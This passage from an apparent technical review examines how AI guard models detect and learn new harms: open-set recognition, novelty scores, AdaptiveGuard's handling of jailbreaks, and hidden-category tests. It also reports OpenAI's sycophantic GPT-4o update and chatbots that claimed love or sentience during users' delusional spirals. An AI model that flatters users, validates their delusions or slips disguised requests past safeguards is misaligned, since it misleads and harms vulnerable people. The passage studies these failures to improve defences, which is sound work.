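In the test that came closest to using a new harm, Bei and colleagues trained the model on four taxonomies and tested it on a fifth whose policies were not in the store. The chance that a random unsafe response scored higher than a random safe one was 93.0%, compared with 95.8% when the model had trained on all five. The taxonomies overlap, which weakens this evidence. Most of them include violence and hate, so a policy from one can catch violations of another. A harder test would remove one harm, such as self-harm, from all of the training data.

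Bei and colleagues also inserted the policies of one taxonomy, Aegis 2.0, using only their descriptions. With these policies, the model reached 92% of the detection score of a model trained on all the taxonomies together, but it was poor at naming the violated policy until it had trained on some examples. They do not report the detection score just before the insertion, and the test on held-out taxonomies suggests that the model would already have caught much of the harmful content using the older policies.

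Training on examples changes the weights, so PolicyMem is only partly a fixed classifier. In a longer test, Bei and colleagues added five taxonomies in sequence, and the store grew from 14 to 77 policies. At each stage they updated the network and replayed old examples. By the end, F1 on unsafe responses from the four earlier taxonomies was on average 1.6% lower than just after the model had learned each one. That is little forgetting, but without a comparison that used replay alone, it is unclear how much the stored policies contributed.

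### Correct verdicts that become wrong

As with a policy reader, fixed weights do not guarantee that old verdicts stay the same after an update. To measure forgetting, a developer has to count the verdicts that were correct before the update and wrong after it. The LiSA, PolicyMem and Class-RAG papers do not report that count.

LiSA's scores limit how many originally correct verdicts can have become wrong. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, the original classifier would get about 91 of 500 test cases wrong, and LiSA would get 19 wrong. So at most 19 of the 409 originally correct verdicts can have become wrong, just under 5%. With 20% of the reports reversed, the limit is about 10%. All of those losses could fall in one rare category.

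In *RADE*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring the share of requests on which two versions of a system give different outcomes, estimated on a fixed set of test items. LiSA's final accuracy would be the same whether it corrected 72 verdicts and spoiled none or corrected all 91 and spoiled 19 others, but the share would be 14.4% in the first case and 22% in the second. Abbas and colleagues point out that a changed outcome may be an improvement, so the developer still has to check which verdicts were right.

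These checks are easiest when a developer adds one entry at a time, because only the items that retrieve that entry need a new verdict. LiSA loses much of this advantage because it rebuilds its rules every day. The rebuild removes duplicates and finds new conflicts, but it can change what the software retrieves for many old items, so the developer would have to rerun the full test set after each rebuild.

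## Recognising inputs that fit no known category

Every update described so far began when someone who knew about the new harm labelled examples, wrote a clause or reported a mistake. Until then, the guard model has no category for the harm but still has to give an answer, usually the most similar known harm or "safe". Researchers have tried to give classifiers another option, "none of these".

### What counts as unknown

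Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). In open-set recognition, the training data covers only some of the classes that the classifier will meet in use. The classifier has to assign inputs from known classes to the right class and reject all other inputs. They measure how far a problem is from the ordinary closed kind with

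openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

where the target classes are the ones the classifier has to identify. A guard model that trains on 14 harm categories, has to identify those 14 and meets 20 in use faces an openness of about 9%.

Three other tasks resemble this one, and researchers often use the names loosely.

| Task | Question | Example for a guard model |
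|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Which known category is this, or is it none of them? | A romance scam, when the taxonomy has no category for scams |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Does this come from a different source than the training data? | A self-harm message in a language missing from the training data |
| Anomaly detection | Is this unusual compared with other data? | A message 50 times longer than average |
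| Abstaining when unsure | Is it unclear which known label is right? | A message that could be a threat or a joke |

The self-harm message in the second row belongs to a known category, so an open-set classifier should label it "self-harm", even though an out-of-distribution detector should flag it. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. It reserves the term "open-set recognition" for new kinds of content and leaves changes in style or image quality to out-of-distribution detection.

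Abstaining is the easiest to confuse with open-set recognition, because both lead the classifier to decline to answer. In the survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues argue that uncertain inputs differ from unknown ones, and that a classifier may be quite certain about an unknown input. They also argue that adding a catch-all class is not enough. A guard model's "safe" class works much like a catch-all, since it receives whatever the model did not learn to classify as harmful.

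### Why a classifier can be confident far from its data

Imagine a classifier that sorts harmful messages into fraud and self-harm using two numerical features. Fraud messages are centred on the point (2, 0) and self-harm messages on (−2, 0), and both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier gives

P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x₁))

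where x₁ is the first feature. The second feature is missing from the formula because it has the same distribution in both classes and doesn't help to tell them apart.

A new kind of message arrives at (2, 10), ten standard deviations from the average fraud message and even farther from the average self-harm message. The classifier gives fraud a probability of 99.97%, the same as for a typical fraud message at (2, 0), because it learned only the boundary between the classes and not how far the training data extends.

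Scheirer and colleagues call the danger of labelling such remote regions open-space risk. One way they define it is

open-space risk = (region labelled "fraud" that is far from known fraud) / (whole region labelled "fraud")

If we consider only points within 30 units of the origin, and count anything more than 3 units from the average fraud message as far away, the open-space risk in this example is about 98%. They propose choosing the classifier that minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. Both parts are necessary because a classifier that accepted only exact copies of its training examples would have no open-space risk but miss almost all real fraud.

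Their own method adds a second boundary parallel to the first, which turns the half-plane labelled "fraud" into a strip. A suitable strip would exclude a message at (10, 0) but still include the one at (2, 10), because the strip has no end in that direction.

### Four ways to score novelty

Most methods calculate a novelty score and reject inputs whose score falls beyond a threshold. Here, zₖ is the classifier's logit for class k, the raw score before it is converted to a probability, and h is the classifier's internal representation of the text.

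The simplest score is the maximum class probability, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input:

maxₖ e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input:

−log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how far the representation is from the nearest class average μ_c:

min over c of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

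Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training data varies in each direction. A deviation counts for less in a direction where ordinary examples vary a lot.

In the two-class example, with logits of 2x₁ and −2x₁, the scores are:

| Message | Maximum probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fraud, at (2, 0) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 0 |
| Halfway between the classes, at (0, 0) | 50% | −0.7 | 2 |
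| Extreme first feature, at (10, 0) | over 99.99% | −20.0 | 8 |
| Extreme second feature, at (2, 10) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 10 |

The first two scores rate the message at (0, 0) as the least familiar, but it is only ambiguous. About 13.5% of ordinary fraud messages are farther from the fraud average than it is. Both scores miss the two remote messages, and the energy score rates the one at (10, 0) as the most familiar. Only the Mahalanobis distance ranks the messages correctly.

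The first two scores are closely related, because the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. Neither is always better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) reports that maximum probability gave the fewest false positives with one image network, while energy gave the fewest with another.

The Mahalanobis distance works in the example because the classifier still has the second feature. A real network may discard a feature that doesn't help it separate the known classes, and the message at (2, 10) would then have the same representation as ordinary fraud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance was larger for a random picture of a dog than for a random picture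 from the known classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, because training hadn't required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

Even when a model retains the right features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis ranking by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed examples of the unknown images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images worked less well for others. *CORE* (2026) adds that estimates of the covariance matrix break down when representations have many dimensions. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate.

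OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed for image networks, combines logits with distances. For each class, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. This gives Fⱼ, the estimated probability that an input is too far out to belong to class j. OpenMax moves part of the logit of each leading class to a new class, "unknown":

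z_unknown = Σⱼ rⱼ Fⱼ zⱼ

where rⱼ gives more weight to the highest-ranked classes. The formula printed in the paper shifts the most from inputs close to the average, which must be a misprint, since it contradicts the description.

For instance, a text might get logits of 6 for fraud, 2 for privacy and 1 for hate, which makes fraud 98% likely. If the text is far enough from known fraud that F is 0.9, and OpenMax adjusts only the top class at full weight, it moves 5.4 of fraud's 6 points to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 95%, and fraud falls to about 1%.

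Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool the network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the total) than a method that rejects an image when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. It was very good at rejecting the artificial images, but Bendale and Boult warn that it may not reject an unknown class closely related to a known one, such as a new kind of shark when another kind is already a known class.

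These scores are also hard to apply to guard models. Iris Content Guard should give a safe message a low score on every output, so low scores can't also indicate an unknown harm. A model with only "safe" and "unsafe" outputs may be 99% sure that a message containing an unknown harm is safe, and this high confidence would wrongly suggest that the message is familiar. With either design, a developer would probably need to measure how far the message's internal representation is from those of the known classes, with safe text as one of them.

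### Do better classifiers notice more?

Vaze and colleagues found that image classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at spotting unknown ones. They measured how well classifiers spotted unknown classes using AUROC, the chance that a random image from a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a random one from an unknown class. Across three methods and the standard benchmarks, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy on the known classes was 0.95. For a more varied set of networks trained on 1,000 classes, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not.

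Vaze and colleagues tested whether improving the classifier helps by training a standard network for longer, with more varied images and softened labels. On the hardest of the usual benchmarks, AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7% with the maximum probability as the score. Using the largest logit instead raised it to 83.0%, compared with 82.5% for a specialised method with the same training improvements. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better general training. They suggest that more accurate classifiers also have better calibrated confidence.

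Unknown classes were harder to detect when they resembled the known ones, and their number mattered much less. On photographs of bird species, AUROC was 88.3% for species unlike the known ones and 79.3% for more similar species. On the 1,000-class problem, similar classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 unknown classes to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. The openness formula only counts classes, so it is a poor measure of how hard a problem is.

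If text behaves the same way, new harms that resemble fraud or safe text will both be hard to recognise as new. The guard model may well block a new scam as fraud anyway, but nothing else will block a harm that resembles safe text, so novelty scores are weakest for the harms where they are most needed.

### When no method can learn to detect the unknown

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under broad conditions, no amount of training data is guaranteed to solve the problem. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as the data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

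One obstacle is overlap. "Can you send me the money tonight?" could come from a relative or from a romance scammer. Suppose that 10% of known texts and 10% of unknown texts come from a shared pool of such wordings, and that a fraction α of all incoming texts is unknown. No rule can separate texts within the pool, so the best one accepts the whole pool if α is below one half and rejects it if α is above. Its error is

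0.1 × min(α, 1 − α)

The training data contains no unknown texts, so it gives no information about α, and the algorithm can't determine which choice is right. If unknown texts make up 1% of the traffic, accepting the pool causes an error of only 0.1%, but the classifier misses every unknown text in the pool.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown data never overlap. A finite set of training examples is consistent with many boundaries for the known data, and unknown data could start just beyond any of them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same group, extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures ranking instead of errors, so switching to that metric doesn't avoid the problem.

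Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that detection isn't always learnable when known and unknown data don't overlap, even if the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if known and unknown data are always separated by more than some fixed distance, because the algorithm can accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data often has this kind of structure.

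Obviously foreign inputs, such as encoded text, probably lie far from ordinary messages, but many harmful inputs don't. For example, advice on hiding an eating disorder can use nearly the same words as advice on fasting before an operation. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a detector will catch any new kind of input, though they don't show that a particular detector will fail on real traffic.

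### New does not mean harmful

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably detect harm. People constantly write about new films, products, illnesses and slang, and almost all of it is harmless. Some new harms also look ordinary, such as a message that gives the wrong polling date.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 (1%) are novel, and 100 of the novel ones (1%) are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of novel messages and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones would flag 9,500 novel messages and 49,500 familiar ones. Only 95 of these 59,000 flagged messages would be novel harms. Reviewers spending 30 seconds on each message would need about 490 hours to read one day's flags.

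| Detector | Messages flagged | Novel harms among them | Messages read per novel harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 59,000 | 95 | 621 |
| 95% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 14,450 | 95 | 152 |
| Perfect | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Reducing false alarms helps a lot, but only up to a point. With the perfect detector, 99 of every 100 flagged messages are still harmless, so blocking them automatically would be a bad policy.

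Novelty detection is more useful when combined with a rough estimate of harm. Suppose a second classifier, perhaps a policy reader with a very broad clause, catches 60% of the novel harms and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Used alone, it would flag about 20,060 messages a day, including 60 novel harms. If it checked only the 59,000 messages flagged by the first detector, and the two made independent errors, it would flag about 1,235, including 57 novel harms. Reviewers would then read about 22 messages per novel harm found, instead of 334. In practice, odd but harmless text might well trigger both classifiers, which would reduce the gain. The combination would also miss 43 of the 100 novel harms.

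Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the strongest case for treating unusual text as suspect. They argue that developers can't list every harm but can describe normal use, and that attacks have to depart from natural language to work. Their system, T3, trains on about 40,000 safe instructions and no harmful text. Three language models turn each message into vectors, which T3 compares with those of safe text. Its measurements include whether the message falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe text and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. T3 flags messages whose combination of measurements is rare for safe text.

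T3 reportedly flagged only 2.0% of safe texts by mistake when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful items in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts. The best competing system wrongly flagged 75.2%. T3 also performed consistently across more than 14 languages after training only on English.

However, the harmful texts in each test came from that test's own dataset, while the safe texts came from the same mix of instructions that T3 had trained on. A system that could only tell social media posts from instructions would also have done very well on OffensEval, but it would have flagged harmless posts too. In the multilingual tests, recognising that a text was not in English could have been enough to do well. A fairer test would use harmless and harmful texts from the same source and in the same language.

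Ganguly and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. T3 wrongly refused 75% fewer requests than traditional methods on OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. That shows an advantage over classifiers that react to alarming words, but it doesn't show how T3 treats harmless text of an unfamiliar kind. The claim that attacks must be unusual also applies mainly to disguised requests, because a person who directly asks for something harmful that no category covers has no reason to write strangely.

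Direct evidence on text is still limited. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that most methods for recognising inputs outside the known categories come from image recognition, and that researchers have done comparatively little work on ones designed for language.

### AdaptiveGuard: from a novelty flag to an update

*AdaptiveGuard*, a paper from September 2025, presents a guard model designed to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks and learn from them through updates like those discussed earlier. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful request past an AI system's safeguards, for example by encoding it or wrapping it in a story. In a preliminary test, Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but between 12% and 50% of the same prompts when they were disguised, depending on which of three disguises was used.

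AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, that labels prompts safe or unsafe. The developers trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from the Aegis dataset, all shorter than 100 characters. They also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to teach it what unfamiliar input looks like. Writing E for the energy score, they added this penalty to the usual loss:

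average over ordinary prompts of max(0, E − m_in)² + average over jailbreaks of max(0, m_out − E)²

The penalty pushes the energy of ordinary prompts below m_in and the energy of jailbreaks above m_out.

Once in use, the system measures the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one. If the smaller distance exceeds the threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it to train a LoRA adapter.

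To test detection, the developers disguised 1,050 unsafe prompts using ten kinds of jailbreak and mixed them with 954 ordinary prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, AdaptiveGuard detected the jailbreaks with 95.5% recall, 96.8% precision and an F1 of 96.1%. The energy score and two others did worse.

Those figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. Precision was high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If jailbreaks made up 1% of a million messages, the same detector would flag about 9,550 of them and about 34,000 ordinary messages, and precision would fall to about 22%.

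The jailbreaks were also less unfamiliar than "unseen" suggests, since the model had trained on thousands of others. The paper doesn't describe checking that the ten kinds were missing from that training set. Li and colleagues argue that training on sample outliers doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a classifier learns to recognise outliers like the samples.

### What AdaptiveGuard learned from the flagged prompts

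For the update test, the developers handled each kind of jailbreak separately, starting from the original model each time. They trained the model on flagged prompts one at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same kind. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Some kinds of jailbreak took up to 38 updates.

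AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts changed by no more than 0.4% during the updates and was about 85% afterwards. The median for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard was 80%. AdaptiveGuard's stability is better evidence that it forgot little than its five-point lead over Llama Guard is, because AdaptiveGuard had trained on Aegis, which was also the source of the ordinary test prompts.

An F1 of 80% is also easy to reach on this test. Of the 954 prompts, 640 are unsafe, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have an F1 of 80.3% if the developers calculated it for the unsafe class. The updates could push a model towards labelling everything unsafe, since they contain only unsafe prompts. When the developers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of an adapter, it caught 100% of every kind of jailbreak, and its F1 on ordinary prompts was between 80.0% and 80.1% each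 time. One would expect these results from a model that had begun to flag nearly everything.

The adapter version did better, but its F1 score doesn't determine its false-positive rate. An F1 of 85.2% could mean that it caught 80% of unsafe prompts and flagged 16% of safe ones, or that it caught 90% and flagged 43%.

They also updated a single model on all ten kinds of attack in sequence, without resetting it. It caught 100% of the test prompts, or 98% on average when they stopped training early on each kind. They conclude that the model retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they describe testing it on each kind just after training on that kind, so these results don't show whether later updates made it forget earlier ones.

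The largest gap is in how flagged prompts get their labels. The paper describes no step in which a person or another model decides whether a flagged prompt is harmful before the system trains on it. The experiments didn't need one because the developers left out false alarms and used only flagged prompts they already knew to be jailbreaks, all of which were disguised unsafe requests.

With real traffic, a system that labelled every flagged message unsafe would train mostly on mistakes, including almost all of the 59,000 daily flags in the example of a million messages. It would then start to block new but harmless topics. In proposing OpenMax, Bendale and Boult suggested that people label rejected inputs before the system learns from them. AdaptiveGuard would need the same step.

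Like the *ContiGuard* experiment, these tests cover new disguises for old harms but no new harm categories. Disguised text is a favourable case for a distance score because it looks so unlike ordinary prompts.

A harder test would remove every self-harm example from the training data and check whether the detector flags plainly worded self-harm messages as unfamiliar. It would also include harmless messages on topics missing from the training data, and harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. If the detector flagged the harmful and harmless messages equally often, its flags would show only that a message was unfamiliar, and someone would still have to read it to tell whether it was harmful.

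## Harms that nobody has yet defined

An unknown-unknown harm fits no category in a guard model's taxonomy, and the developers have not yet thought to define one, so they don't know what to look for. Two more familiar problems are easier to solve. Copyright violations, which Qwen3Guard labelled poorly, are a known harm with few examples, so its developers know what to collect. A request for bomb-making instructions rewritten in classical Chinese is a known harm in a new form, and the existing definition already covers it.

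A harm that is new to one developer may already be familiar to others. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to teach the model to handle 15 new threats, six of which the paper covers in detail. Three of the six were new ways to disguise harmful requests. The other three were kinds of content that the model had never trained on: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. Sangfor learned of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through.

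### What happens to a harm without a category

When a guard model meets such an item, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under a neighbouring category | A threat to publish someone's intimate photos unless they pay, when the taxonomy has no category for blackmail | One more case of sexual content |
| Flagged by a general sense of harm | A request for help with illegal betting, when no category covers gambling | An "unsafe" verdict with a doubtful label |
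| Flagged as unusual | A web page with hidden commands for an AI agent | An alert that someone has to read |
| Passed with high confidence | A chatbot telling a lonely user that it loves them and their friends don't understand them | Nothing |

Flagging a new harm under a similar existing category protects the user but can delay the harm's discovery. If blackmail makes up 2% of the items filed under sexual content, nobody will notice it in the monthly totals.

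A classifier that has learned about harm in general can still perform poorly on a category it hasn't been trained on. Before Sangfor trained its guard model on gambling, the model caught 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests in a test and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. After training, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

Novelty scores, discussed in the previous section, did not help. Sangfor also tested AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself only when its detector flags an input as unfamiliar. Both kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary traffic, so the detector did not flag them and AdaptiveGuard never learned to catch them.

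### Tests that hide a category

Researchers can simulate an undefined harm by removing a category from the training data and then testing the model on it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with an 86-million-parameter classifier and the public dataset WildGuardMix. They removed every training example of four randomly chosen risk topics and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on all the data. The table gives F1 for the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

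| Topic | Trained on everything | Four topics hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall. Recall on copyright would then have fallen from about 77% to 45%.

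Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising words tied to each topic. Overlap between topics is another possible explanation. The training data still included a category for causing material harm through misinformation, which is very close to the hidden disinformation topic. It also included cyberattacks, which resemble fraud, and hate speech, which often contains threats of violence. Copyright had no similar category in the training data, and it was the only topic with a large drop. A harder test would hide whole groups of related topics and measure the false-positive rate, since a classifier that flagged more of everything would do well on all four hidden topics.

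In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) hid the names of categories instead of the examples. They removed half of the categories from the list in the model's input and asked the model whether each unsafe item fitted any that remained. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, tended to force items into the remaining categories. Across seven test sets, their F1 scores for recognising that no category fitted ranged from 15 to 57. ProGuard, a guard model they had trained on this task, scored between 57 and 68.

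Even ProGuard's scores are low for this task. If half of the items had lost their category, a model that always answered "none of these" would have an F1 of 67. ProGuard had probably also trained on examples of most of these harms, so the test mainly measures whether a model can tell that a list is incomplete. That ability would still be useful to reviewers, especially if the model could suggest a name for the missing category. Yu and colleagues scored the suggested names out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, and ProGuard's averages were between 6 and 33.

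Other tests give the classifier even more information about the new harms. *SafeVision* (2025) tested an image guard on eight categories missing from its training data, including gambling, bullying and cults, but gave the guard a written policy and four worked examples. Kang and Li's expansion test of R²-Guard, described earlier, covers only harms that already had a detector.

### Guard models in unfamiliar fields

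*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also known as GuardSet-X, tested 19 guard models on violations from eight fields, including finance, law and education, using rules from more than 150 real policy documents. Coverage was uneven. Llama Guard 4 caught between 55% and 60% of violations on social media but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's older text moderation service caught none in finance or law. Some of these misses are not errors under the models' own policies, which never covered such rules. The benchmark does not hold out categories by design or separate harms that a model had trained on from harms that it had not.

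High recall in a new field can also be misleading. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the legal violations, more than any other model. But half of the benchmark's items are safe, and the model's F1 of 62.2 implies that it also flagged about 92% of the harmless legal texts. It was responding to the legal subject matter rather than separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

Sangfor's three new categories are closer to a natural experiment, because real users sent the requests and nobody had deliberately withheld a category. The table shows F1 scores for several guard models.

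| Guard model | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.9 | 66.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 21.2 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 |
| Sangfor's model, before | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| Sangfor's model, after training on the category | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |

Sangfor's original model scored low partly because the company chose threats that had slipped past it. Territorial misinformation is also a special case, because what counts as false depends on which government's claims the operator accepts, and developers elsewhere have no reason to train a guard model to flag it. YuFeng-XGuard's scores on the other two categories show that one company's guard model may mostly cover a gap in another's.

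Finding out that the categories were needed took longer than training the model on them. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor retrained from the base model on all the data it had kept, and F1 on each of the three categories stayed within one point of its best score in later updates.

### Why a hidden category is an imperfect stand-in

Removing a category from a guard model's training data does not remove what the base model already learned about it. Meta had already trained Llama 2 on a huge amount of web text, including laws, news reports and warnings about fraud, before turning it into Llama Guard. Many base models have also had safety training. A guard model that flags a category left out of its training data may therefore be relying on this earlier training.

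Developers can estimate this effect by giving the base model the same test with a plain instruction to find harmful text. If the base model catches 70% of the hidden category and the guard model catches 75%, training on other harms has added little.

The base model's training data may also include descriptions of a harm that no developer has defined. For example, psychologists wrote about one-sided attachments to television personalities decades before people could chat with an AI system. But the data will contain much less text about a harm that depends on new technology, and little of that text will describe it as harmful. Hidden-category tests therefore probably overestimate how well guard models detect such harms.

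The usual test is also too easy because it removes the hidden category's examples from the training data. Real training data still contains such examples, labeled "safe", as with the 50,000 old records described earlier, and they teach the guard model to let such content through. A more realistic test would keep the examples and label them all "safe", which none of the hidden-category tests above does.

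The choice of categories adds another bias. Researchers can hide only harms that people have already recognised, and these may be easier for a model to detect.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In 2025, OpenAI published several accounts of a harm that its release tests had missed. The accounts cover tests of the chat model and include no results for any guard model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

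The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI released the update, then started to withdraw it three days later.

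Some researchers already knew about this kind of harm. WildGuardMix (2024) had a category for mental-health crises and over-reliance, and Islam and Surdeanu's classifier had an F1 of 94.4 on it. But that category covers what users write, whereas the problem with GPT-4o was in the model's replies. One group may also list a harm that another group doesn't test for when deciding whether to release a product.

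In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, along with mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The company had to write detailed definitions before it could measure this. Clinicians still disagreed about whether responses in these areas were acceptable, agreeing with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier trained on such judgements would therefore learn from inconsistent labels.

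OpenAI then ran the new tests on a model it had released in August, before the tests existed. The table, based on OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent (existing test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |

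OpenAI built all of these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the scores do not reflect how the models perform in ordinary conversations. Even so, the August model did far worse on the two subjects that nobody had tested before its release. The improvement by October is harder to judge from outside the company. Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good.

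### Did classifiers notice?

Adler provides the most direct evidence on classifiers. He studied the chats of Allan Brooks, who had been drawn into a delusion during a long exchange with ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers for studying emotional well-being, but OpenAI had not committed to using them. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, Adler ran some of them on Brooks's conversations afterwards, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks.

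This suggests that a classifier can detect the pattern once someone has defined it. It doesn't show whether any guard model running at the time would have flagged the conversation. Adler chose a case he already knew had gone badly, so the result also gives no false-positive rate. That rate matters because chatbots also agree with people in many harmless conversations.

A guard model that checks one exchange at a time would have particular trouble with this harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined conversations submitted by users, every participant had talked to a chatbot that claimed romantic love or close friendship, and to one that misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Conversations with such claims were about twice as long as those without. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that some conversations seemed to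 begin as role-play or fiction before they turned into real delusions. A declaration of love is harmless in a story, so the classifier needs the messages before and after it to judge it.

Chat models themselves also have trouble with long conversations, which OpenAI lists among the situations where its safeguards need strengthening. Sangfor's update process handles only individual requests and exchanges, so in its current form it could not teach a guard model to recognise a harm that builds up over weeks.

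### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Reviewers often start with items that a classifier is unsure about, but the classifier may confidently label an undefined harm as safe. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost designed a way to find such confident errors. They paid people to look for web pages that a hate speech or adult content classifier would mislabel. They paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake, so people had little reason to submit borderline pages.

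Attenberg and colleagues call these confident mistakes "unknown unknowns", a narrower meaning than harms that nobody has defined. If a classifier confidently passes a page of hate speech, the error is unknown but the category is known, so a judge can check the page against a definition. A company looking for undefined harms would have to pay people for submitting anything harmful that its guard model lets through, and judges would have to decide which submissions deserve a reward without a written rule.

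*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that guides the search for a classifier's confident mistakes. The algorithm divides the classifier's confident predictions into groups of similar items, then chooses which group a human should check next. It favours groups where people have already found mistakes but still tries the others. For example, a model trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats may confidently call a white dog a cat. After a reviewer finds one such mistake, the algorithm selects similar pictures more often for checking.

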